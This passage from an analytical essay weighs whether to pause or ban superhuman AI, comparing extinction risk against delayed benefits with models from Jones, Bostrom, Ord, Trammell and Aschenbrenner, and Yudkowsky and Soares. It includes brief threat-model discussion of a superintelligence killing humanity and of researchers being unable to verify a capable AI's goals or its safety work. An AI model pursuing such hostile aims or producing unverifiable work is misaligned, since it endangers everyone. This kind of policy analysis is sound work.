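In Jones's model, a planner who cares more about the distant future accepts less extinction risk if AI doesn't lengthen lives, but can accept more if it does. With γ at 2, lowering the net discount rate from 1 percent to −0.45 percent reduces the break-even risk for infinite income from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. If AI also halves mortality, the same change raises the break-even risk from 30 to 91 percent.

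The net discount rate is the planner's own discount rate minus the birth rate, so it can be negative when the planner counts future births. Jones keeps births per person constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow half a percentage point faster forever. After 1,000 years it would be about 150 times larger than without AI (own arithmetic). A planner who counts all those people and barely discounts them will accept almost any extinction risk so that they can be born.

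Jones replies that his conclusion does not depend on endless population growth. If the same number of people were born every year, and AI doubled their lifespans without changing anything else, a planner with no discount rate would accept a risk of up to 50 percent. That is still very high, but it is far below the 91 percent in his main example, and the difference shows how much population growth raises the acceptable risk there.

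Both calculations also assume that people who refuse AI now will never get the longer lives. But a patient planner would lose little if those lives arrived a century late, and would have a strong reason to wait if waiting made AI safer. Jones acknowledges that delay may be best for as long as the risk can still be lowered.

### Adding a pause

Most proposed caps would delay AI rather than permanently ban it, so Jones's break-even risks overstate the loss from a temporary cap. With γ = 2, starting AI one year late loses about 0.2 percent of the value of the future if AI brings only growth, and about 0.6 percent if it also halves mortality. When the launch risk is small, a one-year delay makes up for this loss if it lowers that risk by about 0.2 percentage points in the first case or 0.6 in the second (own arithmetic).

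Tom Houlden (2024), in a post also titled *The AI Dilemma*, adds a pause to Jones's first model and lets incomes grow by 2 percent a year while the AI is switched off, so refusing it gives up less growth. At 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk, a planner with nearly logarithmic utility runs the AI for 15 years instead of 37. With γ at 2, the planner doesn't start the AI at any discount rate below 7 percent (own arithmetic), whereas in Jones's original result it runs for 4.5 years.

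Houlden then supposes that AI would raise growth to 30 percent and that a six-month pause would cut the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. In the best case he considers, the pause raises the discounted value of the future by 3.27 percent. The pause raises that value only when risk aversion is low and either the discount rate is also low or the pause achieves the larger cut. In the other cases it slightly lowers the value, because it delays the growth.

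He also looks for the best length of pause if the yearly risk keeps falling while people wait. In his original table, the best pauses were 5 and 13 years in two cases with low risk aversion, and no pause was best in most others. In August 2025 he added a correction explaining that his code had settled on solutions that were better than nearby ones but not the best overall. The corrected version found worthwhile pauses that were missing from the table.

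Before the correction, the table had suggested that risk-averse planners should not pause. The best pause is actually about 14 years with γ at 2, a 2 percent discount rate, 30 percent growth under AI, and a yearly risk that starts at 1 percent and falls by about 10 percent a year (own arithmetic). Houlden advises against taking his numbers too literally and notes that a pause makes AI safer only if people use the time for safety work.

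Both authors assume that nothing else threatens humanity while AI is switched off. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, criticize models of this kind because, if dangerous technologies already exist, faster progress can lower the total risk by bringing solutions sooner or by making people rich enough to spend more on safety. They conclude that the growth rate that minimizes risk is usually above zero and may be high. This is a reason to doubt that stopping all progress would be safe, though a cap on AI alone would keep some of the same benefits.

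### How much to spend on safety

In his 2025 paper, Jones assumes that AI development will continue and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than the country's yearly output of about $85,000 per person. He compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of a year's output in response to a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3 percent.

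How much people should spend on reducing AI risk depends on how much safety the money buys. In Jones's main example, AI carries a 1 percent extinction risk over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's output would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of output every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. This counts only the interests of people alive now. Including one future generation as large as the present population raises the best level of spending to 29.5 percent of output a year.

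Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also runs 10 million simulations with values drawn at random, including extinction risks between 0 and 2 percent. The best level of spending on reducing the risk averages 8.1 percent of output. It is zero in a third of the runs, because the risk is very small or spending does little to reduce it. Jones told Stanford GSB (2026), his business school's magazine, that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". That conclusion is reasonable if safety research works at least moderately well, but the results depend on his figures for its effectiveness, which are assumptions.

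### Is a 10 percent chance of extinction like losing 10 percent of people?

Jones's planner treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies and the certain death of 10 percent of the population as equally bad, because each person faces the same chance of dying either way. Jones acknowledges that many people would consider the first much worse, and that adopting their view could lower the risk his planner accepts. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs growth* objected that the paper ignores the real arguments against extinction and so "massively overvalues" risky options.

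A disaster that killed 10 percent of people would kill about 820 million. At today's birth and death rates, the population would return to its previous size in roughly 12 years (own arithmetic), but it would never recover from extinction. Jones's second model does not capture this difference because it assumes births are a fixed share of the population, so a 10 percent loss leaves the population permanently 10 percent smaller than it would otherwise have been.

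One way to treat a one in ten chance of extinction as worse than the certain loss of a tenth of the population is to make the planner risk-averse about humanity's total welfare as well as about individual incomes. If the planner judges outcomes by the square root of total welfare, for example, the certain loss lowers the value of the future by about 5 percent, while the extinction risk lowers it by 10 percent. With γ at 2, the break-even risk then falls from 4.9 to 2.5 percent for growth alone, and from 29 to 16 percent when mortality also halves (own arithmetic). The square root is an arbitrary choice, and a stronger aversion to extinction would lower both figures further.

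On a strict person-affecting view, Jones's equal treatment of the two cases is easier to defend. The living have the same chance of survival in both, and a disaster that killed 10 percent would also leave billions of people in mourning. For anyone who counts future people, much depends on whether those people would get the benefits of AI anyway. Suppose their lives together matter ten times as much as the lives of people now alive, and would go equally well whether AI arrived now or later. Future people would then gain nothing from getting AI sooner, but would never live if it caused extinction, and the acceptable risk would fall from 29 percent to under 4 percent (own arithmetic).

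## The case for caution on behalf of future people

In *Astronomical Waste*, written more than twenty years before his paper on timing, Bostrom (2003) asked what humanity loses by developing advanced technology late. He concluded that the loss is enormous, and that people who care about it should still put safety ahead of speed. He was writing about settling space, not AI in particular, but his reasoning applies to any technology that could either open up a very long future or end it.

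### Lives lost for each second of delay

Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their light, and energy that escapes today cannot support anyone later. A civilization that starts settling space a century late therefore permanently loses energy it could have used by starting earlier.

Bostrom estimates the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. It holds about ten trillion (10^13) stars. If people stay biological and 10^10 of them can live around an average star, the supercluster could support 10^23 people at a time. If each life lasts a century, or about 3 × 10^9 seconds, each second of delay loses more than 10^13 possible lives, over a thousand times the present human population.

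His other estimate assumes minds could run on computers. Using published designs for very advanced machines, he supposes one star could power 10^42 operations a second, and that a human brain performs about 10^17. The supercluster's stars could then power 10^38 minds at once. If each life lasts a century, a century's delay would prevent 10^38 lives, or about 10^29 for each second of delay.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković had earlier made a higher estimate of 10^46 lives per century. Bostrom does not use it as a lower bound because it assumes that a civilization could use all the wasted energy, which no known technology comes close to doing. He considers the exact figure unimportant as long as it is huge.

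Taken alone, these numbers seem to be a strong reason to move as fast as possible, because bringing settlement forward by one second would do more good than almost any charity could.

### Why the same numbers favor safety

Extinction would eliminate that entire future, whereas a delay loses only the years it lasts. If the future would last T years and each year is equally valuable, a delay of d years loses a fraction d/T of the total value. Raising the risk of extinction by one percentage point reduces the expected value by a hundredth of that total. If T is a billion years, the two losses are equal when d is 10 million years.

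Bostrom argues that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of "over 10 million years", because galaxies last for billions of years. He concludes that utilitarians, who want to maximize total wellbeing, should simply minimize existential risk.

The number of lives per second cancels out of this calculation, whether it is 10^13 or 10^29, because delay and extinction destroy lives of the same kind. The exchange rate depends only on the length of the future. Someone who thinks people will never leave Earth can therefore accept the same rate, provided that humanity could last for the billion years or so that the planet may stay habitable.

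At this rate, a ten-year cap on AI would be worthwhile if it lowered the total risk of extinction by more than one in 100 million. In Bostrom's later models, the best delay for people now alive was about eight months if the launch risk started at 20 percent and fell by 10 percent a year. With the same launch risk, the best delay for someone who values every year of a billion-year future equally is about 160 years, by which time the risk has fallen to around one in 100 million (own arithmetic). This assumes that nothing else threatens humanity in the meantime.

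An online encyclopedia entry on *astronomical waste* separates two ideas that writers often confuse. Bostrom's phrase refers to the value lost by expanding into space late, but people commonly use it for the value lost by never expanding, which the entry suggests calling "astronomical stakes". The case for caution rests on the stakes being much larger than the waste. It supports only a temporary cap, since a permanent one could itself be an existential catastrophe. Applied to AI, it also assumes that a system that killed everyone would not go on to create an equally good future of its own.

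Bostrom's argument requires that the good of many lives adds up, at least in large part, and that later lives don't count for much less because they are later. It doesn't require strict utilitarianism, and friendship, character or self-expression could be part of what makes future lives valuable. He says that "some degree" of discounting is compatible with his conclusion, but it can't be much. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, avoiding one percentage point of risk justifies only about one year of delay, and at 3 percent about four months (own arithmetic). The patient planner in Jones's model favored taking large risks because the model did not allow for waiting.

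### How much of the universe a year of delay costs

Delay also causes a loss that Bostrom's count of stars leaves out, because the universe is expanding and distant galaxies are moving permanently out of reach. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford, calculates how quickly this happens. He defines the "affectable universe" as everything that a signal sent from Earth today could ever reach, which is a sphere with a radius of 16.5 billion light years containing about 20 billion galaxies.

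The reachable universe has a radius of about 16.5 billion light years, which shrinks by about one light year per year. Because volume depends on the cube of the radius, about one part in 5 billion of the volume is lost each year. This is roughly three galaxies a year, or thousands of stars every second. Yet a delay of a million years would lose only about 0.02 percent of what is now in reach, and a delay of 50 million years would lose 1 percent. Delay becomes serious on a scale of billions of years, with about 20 percent gone after one billion.

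At one part in 5 billion a year, a ten-year cap would forfeit one part in 500 million of the reachable universe, and a century-long cap one part in 50 million (own arithmetic). Ord notes that a year of delay would make up for its loss if it improved the chance of success, the speed of spacecraft or the quality of what people built by one part in 5 billion. He had already used that figure in *The precipice* (2020) to argue against "a grand strategy of haste".

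These proportions are nearly the same for spacecraft travelling at 2 percent of the speed of light as for light itself, so they don't depend on extreme engineering. They are based on the standard model of cosmology, in which the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating, and Ord warns that this is not settled science. But the model would have to be vastly wrong for a delay of ten or a hundred years to matter on this scale.

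### What Bostrom said in 2003 about people now alive

The last section of the 2003 paper contains the beginnings of the 2026 one. There, Bostrom considers the person-affecting view. On this view, extinction is bad because it cuts short the lives of people already alive, and the 10^29 possible people per second are not counted.

Bostrom considers the case where nobody now alive will live long enough to benefit from settling space. Sudden extinction would then take an average of 40 years of life from each of about six billion people. He calls this a large disaster, but one comparable in scale to poverty, hunger and disease. Preventing it would be very important but would not take priority over everything else.

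But some people now alive might survive that long, if medicine learned to halt aging in time. Bostrom thinks it would be unwise to put the chance of this below 1 percent, given how poor technological forecasts have been. Even a small chance of billions of years of excellent life could be worth a great deal to the person who has it. These people benefit only if both they and humanity survive, and Bostrom writes that this should lead a utilitarian who cares about existing people "to emphasize speed". She has to weigh deaths from old age against the risk of catastrophe, whereas a utilitarian who also counts future people should always choose safety.

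The 2026 models quantify that weighing. Bostrom's two papers differ because he mostly counted possible future people in 2003 and left them out in 2026, not because he changed his mind.

### If the danger never passes

A billion-year future is likely only if the yearly risk of extinction becomes extremely small. The philosopher David Thorstad has used this point to argue against people who think that humanity faces high risks and conclude that reducing them is overwhelmingly important. If the risks stay high, humanity will probably not last long anyway, so surviving one danger gains much less.

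If the yearly risk of extinction is constant, the expected length of the future in years is one divided by that risk. When only people now alive counted, one percentage point of extinction risk equalled 16 months of ordinary deaths. The table shows how this comparison changes when future people also count. It assumes that people stay on Earth, that births continue at 132 million a year, and that superhuman AI would prevent every ordinary death (own arithmetic).

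| Yearly risk of extinction after AI | Expected length of the future | Delay worth one percentage point of launch risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 3.5 years |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 23 years |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 210 years |
| 1 in 870,000 | 870,000 years | 18,500 years |

The last row uses an upper limit on the risk from natural causes such as asteroids and volcanoes, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner take from a 2019 study by Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues. All four delays are far below 10 million years, so Thorstad's objection greatly weakens the argument from the original exchange rate. But even in the most pessimistic row, counting future people more than doubles the delay that a given cut in risk can justify.

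The usual reply is that the present danger is temporary. Carl Sagan, Derek Parfit and Ord have suggested that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", in which it can destroy itself but has not yet learned how to avoid doing so. One reason Ord gives for why the danger might pass is that a civilization spread across many planets and stars would survive the loss of any one of them.

Spreading across many settlements protects well against asteroids and local wars, but less well against a hostile AI, which could also travel between them. Ord himself says war or ideology could spread between settlements until the expansion of space cuts them off from one another. Trammell and Aschenbrenner report Thorstad's finding that people have mostly asserted the time of perils hypothesis without defending it.

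Supporters of caution can answer that even a small chance of being right is enough. If there is a 1 percent chance that the risk will fall almost to zero and humanity will last a billion years, the expected length of the future is at least 10 million years, even if humanity would otherwise die out soon. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on the 1 percent figure, which nobody has measured.

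### Predicting effects over millions of years

The effects of most actions fade or become impossible to trace. Nobody in the year 1000 could have chosen a policy for its effects on people today. The year one million is about a thousand times further from us than the year 1000 is, so one might reasonably doubt that anyone can choose an AI policy for the sake of people living then.

Extinction is unusual because it is permanent. If it happened this century, we can know that nobody would be alive in a million years without knowing anything else about that time. The argument for caution depends on a prediction about whether a cap would make extinction more or less likely over the next few decades.

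It is difficult to predict whether a cap would lower or raise the risk of extinction. Suppose someone is 51 percent confident that a ten-year cap would lower the risk by one percentage point, and 49 percent confident that it would raise it by the same amount. The expected benefit is 0.02 points, or one in 5,000. At Bostrom's exchange rate, this outweighs the loss from ten years' delay about 20,000 times over (own arithmetic). If the two probabilities are swapped, the case against the cap is equally strong.

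On this view, the cures and wealth that a cap postpones barely affect the decision, which depends on whether the cap raises or lowers the total risk. Someone nearly undecided on that question would still reach a very strong conclusion, and a small change in the evidence would reverse it. This is a good reason not to rely on the calculation alone, particularly when following it would require people now alive to give up something certain.

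The argument also depends on the long future being good. Bostrom considers this a modest assumption, since any civilization able to settle the supercluster could probably provide the minimum conditions for a worthwhile life. But a civilization that can provide them may not do so, as the present treatment of many poor people shows. Ord adds that values might drift over such long periods until something very different had replaced the original civilization, and he finds it unclear whether that would be better or worse. If the future could be very bad as well as very good, preventing extinction is worth less, and it matters more what kind of future humanity is heading for.

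### Is it good to create happy people?

Many people think it is good to make existing people happier but see no good in creating more happy people. A person who is never born doesn't miss anything, so nobody is wronged when 10^29 lives fail to begin each second. Those who hold this view can still want to prevent extinction, because it would kill everyone alive, but they have no reason to accept millions of years of delay for a small cut in risk.

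Bostrom takes the view seriously and explains its implications in a footnote. Almost any large policy changes who meets whom and when they conceive children. Worlds with and without a cap on AI would soon contain different people, so hardly anyone born much later could say the cap had made them better or worse off. On this view, effects on future generations therefore provide "no general moral reasons for action".

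This is also the main difficulty with the view. It implies that a policy that left people in 2300 poor and sick would wrong none of them if their lives were still worth living and they would not have existed otherwise. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. Most people find this implication hard to accept, which gives them a reason to care about future people in a way that does not depend on who they are.

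They need not accept Bostrom's total, however. One could hold that whoever lives in the future should live well, without thinking that there should be as many of them as possible. This would be a reason to avoid leaving behind a damaged or dangerous world, but it would give little reason to prevent extinction, after which nobody lives badly. Another common view is that creating miserable people is bad but creating happy people is neutral. On that view, settling the galaxies would at best make no difference and could do harm.

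Giving future lives some weight without letting them dominate is hard. At 132 million births a year, a billion years on Earth would bring about 1.3 × 10^17 people. If each of them counted for only a millionth as much as a person alive today, they would together count for about 16 times the present population (own arithmetic). One possible solution is Bostrom's "moral parliament", provided that no view gets extra votes because it implies larger stakes. The impersonal view would then favour a longer wait but would not settle the matter by itself.

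### Whether faster progress could lower the total risk

The objections so far are all reasons to place less value on preventing extinction. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and the economist Philip Trammell accept that preventing extinction is valuable but dispute that going slower does so. In his first draft, from 2019, Aschenbrenner argued that faster growth during a time of perils raises the risk at first but improves humanity's chances in the long run. He wrote that even a short period of stagnation could "substantially curtail the future of humanity".

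The December 2024 version of the joint paper begins with a simple model. Each level of technology A carries a yearly risk of catastrophe δ(A), and the probability of surviving forever is

S = e^(−X), where X is the sum of the yearly risks over all future time.

Suppose humanity must pass through a dangerous stretch of technological development that takes a century and carries a 0.5 percent risk of catastrophe each year, after which it is safe. X is then 0.5, and the chance of survival is 61 percent. If progress is twice as fast, the stretch takes 50 years, X is 0.25 and the chance rises to 78 percent. If progress stops halfway, the yearly risk never ends, and catastrophe is eventually certain (own arithmetic). Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the same point by imagining a return to the world of 1924, which might lower the yearly risk but would force people to live through the nuclear standoffs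 of the past century again.

If later technology never becomes safe, catastrophe comes eventually, however fast progress is. So in this model, faster progress either improves the chance of long-term survival or doesn't affect it.

In the simple model, halving the time spent at each level halves the total risk, however high the danger peaks. A commenter in a forum thread, *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, objected that speeding through the dangerous period would probably fail if the peak were high enough. This is wrong within the model, but the objection holds if moving faster raises the peak, for example by leaving less time for testing.

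The simple model gives no reason to expect that danger will ever decline. For that, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who can give up some consumption for safety. Consumption is A × x, where x is a number from 0 to 1 that the planner chooses, and the yearly risk is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β, with β greater than both α and 1, and α above zero.

Here δ̄ is a constant, α measures how much more dangerous technology becomes as it advances, and β measures how strongly restraint lowers the danger. If α is 1 and β is 2, doubling technology doubles the risk when x stays the same. But if the planner also halves x, consumption doesn't change and the risk falls to half its original level (own arithmetic). As in Jones's models, people choose more safety as they grow richer, so the yearly risk can rise and later fall, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. People who expect faster growth also protect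 themselves more today, because they have more to lose.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this model survives Thorstad's criticism of the earlier draft. It does supply what he asked for, a mechanism that could end the time of perils, but it is less certain that the mechanism works. In the 2019 draft, Aschenbrenner conceded that catastrophe may be unavoidable if a larger economy adds enough danger and safety research soon yields diminishing returns. The mechanism also needs somebody to act on society's growing wish for safety. Companies and governments racing to build AI may not do so, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner name extreme policy failures as one of the main cases in which acceleration raises the risk.

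Their result is weakest as an argument against a cap on AI alone. It concerns speeding up all technology in equal proportion, whereas a cap would hold back one technology while vaccines, monitoring and safety research went on. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example where the risk in year t is the level of a dangerous technology divided by (1 + t)², because safety measures improve independently. If the technology grows like the square root of 1 + t, the chance of survival is about 14 percent. If it grows faster than 1 + t, survival is impossible. If it stays at its starting level while safety keeps improving, the chance is 37 percent (own arithmetic). This last case is close to what supporters of a cap hope for.

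The case for caution also depends heavily on whether the danger comes from having a technology or from creating it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the danger from creating it transition risk. If building the first superhuman AI is like a single dangerous experiment, timing alone doesn't change the risk, and waiting reduces it only if people learn something useful in the meantime.

The economist Li Gan applies this distinction to AI in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), separating the monthly danger of having a model in use from the danger of each step to a stronger one. Spreading the same steps over more months adds to the danger from use and leaves the danger from the steps unchanged, while safety research lowers both from then on. In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan shows that if safety research achieves nothing and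 models in use are dangerous, slowing capability research steadily raises the total risk. If all the danger comes from the steps and safety research makes progress, slowing down never raises the total risk and usually lowers it.

A cap would forbid the most dangerous steps while it lasted, but human-level systems would stay in use and other threats would continue. If those other threats carried a risk of 0.1 percent a year and a successful launch would end them, the 160-year wait calculated above would shrink to about 29 years (own arithmetic). This calculation uses a rule that Gan credits partly to a 2021 model by Damon Binder: wait only while further delay removes more risk than it adds. Launching after 29 years would carry a risk of just under 1 percent, compared with 19 percent at the end of the wait in Bostrom's model for existing people.

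## The case that the benefits are not yet safely on offer

Yudkowsky and Soares's case for banning superhuman AI doesn't depend on the interests of future people. They think a system built in the next few years would kill everyone now alive, including the patients it was supposed to cure, so a ban would deprive those patients of almost nothing. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they make this prediction about any superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques" (quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website). They don't claim that superintelligence must be deadly, and they hope people will build it one day.

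### Why they expect a launch to fail

Yudkowsky and Soares describe today's AI systems as grown rather than built. Developers train a system on huge amounts of data without fully understanding the result, so they cannot be sure what it will try to do once it is more capable than they are. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the book's online supplement, argues that people could solve this problem in principle but are nowhere close to doing so.

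They also doubt that people can solve it in the usual way, by learning from mistakes. Humanity survived the errors of alchemists, who fooled themselves for centuries about turning lead into gold, but a serious error with the first superintelligence would leave nobody to correct it.

Many AI researchers hope that AI will do much of the safety work itself. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that any system able to solve a problem that the best human researchers cannot would already be clever enough to be dangerous, and that people could not check whether its solution was sound. Their disagreement with Bostrom is partly factual. He expects researchers to learn fastest once they have the finished system in a closed environment, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares think that by then it may be too late to learn anything.

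### What a ban would give up

Their claim about the cost of a ban comes down to one line:

expected benefit forgone = (1 − p) × B,

where p is the launch risk and B is everything a successful launch would bring. If p is 99 percent, a ban gives up a hundredth of B. If p is 10 percent, it gives up nine tenths. Yudkowsky and Soares put p close to 1, and so they answer the charge that delay costs lives by saying that "superintelligence kills exactly the same people". They write this in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, where they also compare launching now to jumping off a cliff because one dislikes the altitude.

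But a small chance of a very large benefit can still be worth a lot. In Bostrom's choice between launching now and never launching, a 95 percent risk that launching kills everyone at once still leaves 70 expected years of life (0.05 × 1,400), more than the 40 expected without AI. At a 99 percent risk, launching gives only 14 years, so Bostrom's arithmetic favors the ban. Nobody can estimate the danger of an unprecedented technology precisely enough to tell those two risks apart.

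Yudkowsky and Soares call the choice between now and never a false one, because people could also build superintelligence later and more safely. Bostrom's own timing model supports them on this point. If the risk from launching starts at 95 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best launch date is about 15 years away, and waiting until then raises expected lifespan from 70 years to about 790. If the risk falls by only 1 percent a year, waiting 31 years still raises expected lifespan to about 220 (own arithmetic). At a 95 percent risk, launching immediately is the best choice only if waiting barely reduces the risk.

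### Which premises a supporter of the ban can reject

Even in the now-or-never case, people can reject the claim that an expected 70 years of life is better than 40. They may doubt that a successful launch would extend life so much. At a 95 percent risk, a launch is worth it only if success gives people more than 800 years on average, so anyone who expects superhuman AI to add only a few decades should refuse. Someone who discounts later years at 3 percent should also refuse, because the gamble is then worth 1.6 present years and the ordinary 40 years are worth 18 (own arithmetic).

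Another argument for discounting the benefits is that a person who has reached about seventy has already had a full life and gains little from more years. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and rejects it. He suspects that long lives sound unappealing mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. Even today many old people value their time highly. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. Yudkowsky and Soares cannot easily use the "full cup" argument, since they think that the right sort of AI could offer immortality.

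The averaging is easier to reject, since a person may reasonably refuse a gamble that will almost certainly kill them, even if its average outcome is better. Very little risk aversion is needed to justify refusing. In Bostrom's formula for the value of a long life, launching at a 95 percent risk stops being worthwhile once γ, the risk-aversion parameter, exceeds about 0.16. His central value of 0.26 lowers the break-even risk from 97 to 93 percent (own arithmetic).

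Finally, supporters of the ban can insist on counting future people. Yudkowsky and Soares want humanity's descendants to explore the stars and build a civilization there, so for them extinction would destroy far more than 40 years of life per living person.

### Making people smarter first

A permanent ban would also prevent everything Yudkowsky and Soares hope for. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, which is hostile to their outlook, quotes a 2024 report from their Machine Intelligence Research Institute saying that never building smarter-than-human systems "would be tragic". They also doubt that a ban could hold forever. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, they predict that researchers would eventually find much cheaper ways to build AI, or that someone would evade the rules, so the ban has to last long enough for something else to work.

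Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer to use biotechnology to make some people considerably more intelligent than Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann. These people would work out how to build a safe superintelligence, which would deliver the postponed cures and wealth. Yudkowsky and Soares expect enhanced researchers to notice their own wishful thinking and to know when an idea will really work. They think these researchers would keep ordinary human motives, which nobody knows how to give an AI. They concede that a small group of geniuses might try to seize power, and suggest choosing visibly altruistic people, raising their intelligence slowly and placing them in a well-designed institution.

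The plan would be slow. Yudkowsky and Soares say that many enhanced researchers would need years or decades to solve the problem, and that they could not do it while companies were racing to build AI, so the ban has to come first. If the method works only on embryos, the first researchers would also need about 25 years to grow up and train. If their research then took 15 years, a launch would be about 40 years away, even if doctors could start tomorrow (own arithmetic). A treatment for adults would save most of those 25 years.

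The evidence for the enhancement plan is thin. Yudkowsky and Soares say they have spoken with biotechnology researchers who see promising approaches, but they don't name the researchers or describe the approaches. They admit that they are not experts in the field and that whether the plan would work is "very uncertain". They claim with confidence only that enhancement deserves more money and study than it gets. They add that people who dislike the idea can still support the ban.

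### Ordinary medicine and brain preservation

People could also pursue longer lives directly. Yudkowsky and Soares point to gene therapy and cancer vaccines, which they think researchers have barely begun to exploit, and to narrow tools that could speed up this work. They give no dates. Bostrom doubts that AI short of superintelligence would quickly reduce death rates, because new treatments must pass long clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. He thinks an anti-ageing breakthrough without superhuman AI becomes more plausible after several decades.

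The riskier an immediate launch is, the less ordinary medicine would have to achieve to match it. At 95 percent risk, medicine would have to raise average remaining life from 40 years to 70, which would be a huge achievement but is at least imaginable. At 50 percent risk, the average would have to reach 700 years.

For people who will die before any of this arrives, Yudkowsky and Soares recommend brain preservation. Technicians would preserve a patient's brain after the heart stops, in the hope that later medicine could revive the person. They say this offers better odds than a rogue superintelligence. Suppose everyone could have their brain preserved, and each had some chance of being revived and living another 1,400 years. If the launch risk is 95 percent, a revival chance of just over 2 percent would be enough to beat an immediate launch. At a launch risk of 50 percent, the chance would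 have to be about 47 percent (own arithmetic).

No one has revived a preserved human brain, so even the 2 percent is a guess. Many people also die suddenly, or far from any clinic that could preserve them. And if revival requires superhuman AI, preserved patients depend on the ban ending as much as living people do.

### The people who die during the ban

The main reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is that people who die during a long ban never receive the postponed benefits, unless brain preservation saves them. At the present rate, about 2.5 billion people would die during a 40-year ban, and the ageing of the population would raise that number.

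This reply would fail if a launch today carried a 95 percent risk, because the expected death toll of launching would be 7.8 billion. The reply gets stronger as the risk falls. Suppose a 40-year ban ended with a perfectly safe launch. A person alive today could then expect about 1,010 more years on average, allowing for the chance of dying before the launch. An immediate launch with a 28 percent risk would give the same average. If the later launch still carried a 10 percent risk, the break-even risk for an immediate launch would be about 35 percent (own arithmetic). Including the ageing of the population would raise that figure somewhat, and medical improvements during the ban would lower it.

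So Yudkowsky and Soares need much less than near-certainty to defend a long ban on behalf of people now alive. A 50% launch risk would be enough, provided the ban ended and people used the time well.

### How many experts share the premise

Few AI researchers put the risk near 95 percent. In December 2024 the research group AI Impacts asked people who had published at leading AI venues how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. It published the results in September 2026. The median answer was 10 percent and the mean 18.3 percent, according to a Hungarian report on the results, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents put the likelihood at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or more.

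The median had doubled from 5 percent in the 2023 survey to 10 percent, but the mean had hardly moved from the 16.2 percent that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives for 2023. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the jump in the median may exaggerate how much opinion changed.

Only about a tenth of the researchers invited in 2024 replied, and those who worry about the subject may have been more willing to answer. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 round because he thought many questions assumed the existential-risk perspective. AI Impacts also warns that the sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less.

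Some people from those companies are more alarmed, though still far from certain. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to the L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares the risk to a coin toss, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje*.

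None of these figures exactly measures the launch risk in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. A researcher who says 10 percent could still think a launch with today's methods very dangerous, but may expect safety methods to improve before anyone builds superhuman AI, or may doubt that anyone will build it soon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* comes closer by asking about separate scenarios. In its survey of May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 10 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if it matched or surpassed the best humans by 2030, and a 2 percent chance if it was still only a capable assistant in 2030. Extinction would be less likely in both scenarios, since most catastrophes on that scale would leave survivors.

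Someone who put the launch risk at 10 percent and cared only about people now alive should reject a 40-year ban. An immediate launch would give those people 1,260 expected years of life each, about a quarter more than a ban that ended with a perfectly safe launch (own arithmetic).

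## The case that narrow tools could deliver most of the value

Some supporters of a cap argue that limiting general superhuman AI need not limit superhuman medicine or science, because a system can design drugs better than any chemist without being able to do everything else. The arguments so far mostly rest on the opposite assumption, that people get the cures and the danger together or get neither. If these supporters are right, a cap would forgo much less of AI's benefit than the earlier calculations suggest, and Jones's economic case for accepting a large risk of extinction is much weaker.

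### Three properties that are dangerous together

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, works out this position in detail. He traces the worst dangers to the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Autonomy is how far a system acts without people, generality is the range of tasks it can take on, and intelligence is how well it does them. Humans are effective because they have all three, and a machine that had all three at the level of top experts could replace them entirely. Aguirre would forbid that combination and anything beyond it.

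Aguirre's proposal would leave a great deal legal, including systems with only one of the three properties of autonomy, generality and high capability. A program that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor very capable. A small language model is general but weak and passive. AlphaGo, the Go program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, is superhuman at one board game. Systems with two of these properties are more useful and riskier. A self-driving car acts on its own within a narrow field, while an "oracle" could answer expert questions on every subject but never act. Aguirre would allow these too, with stricter rules the closer a system came to having all three.

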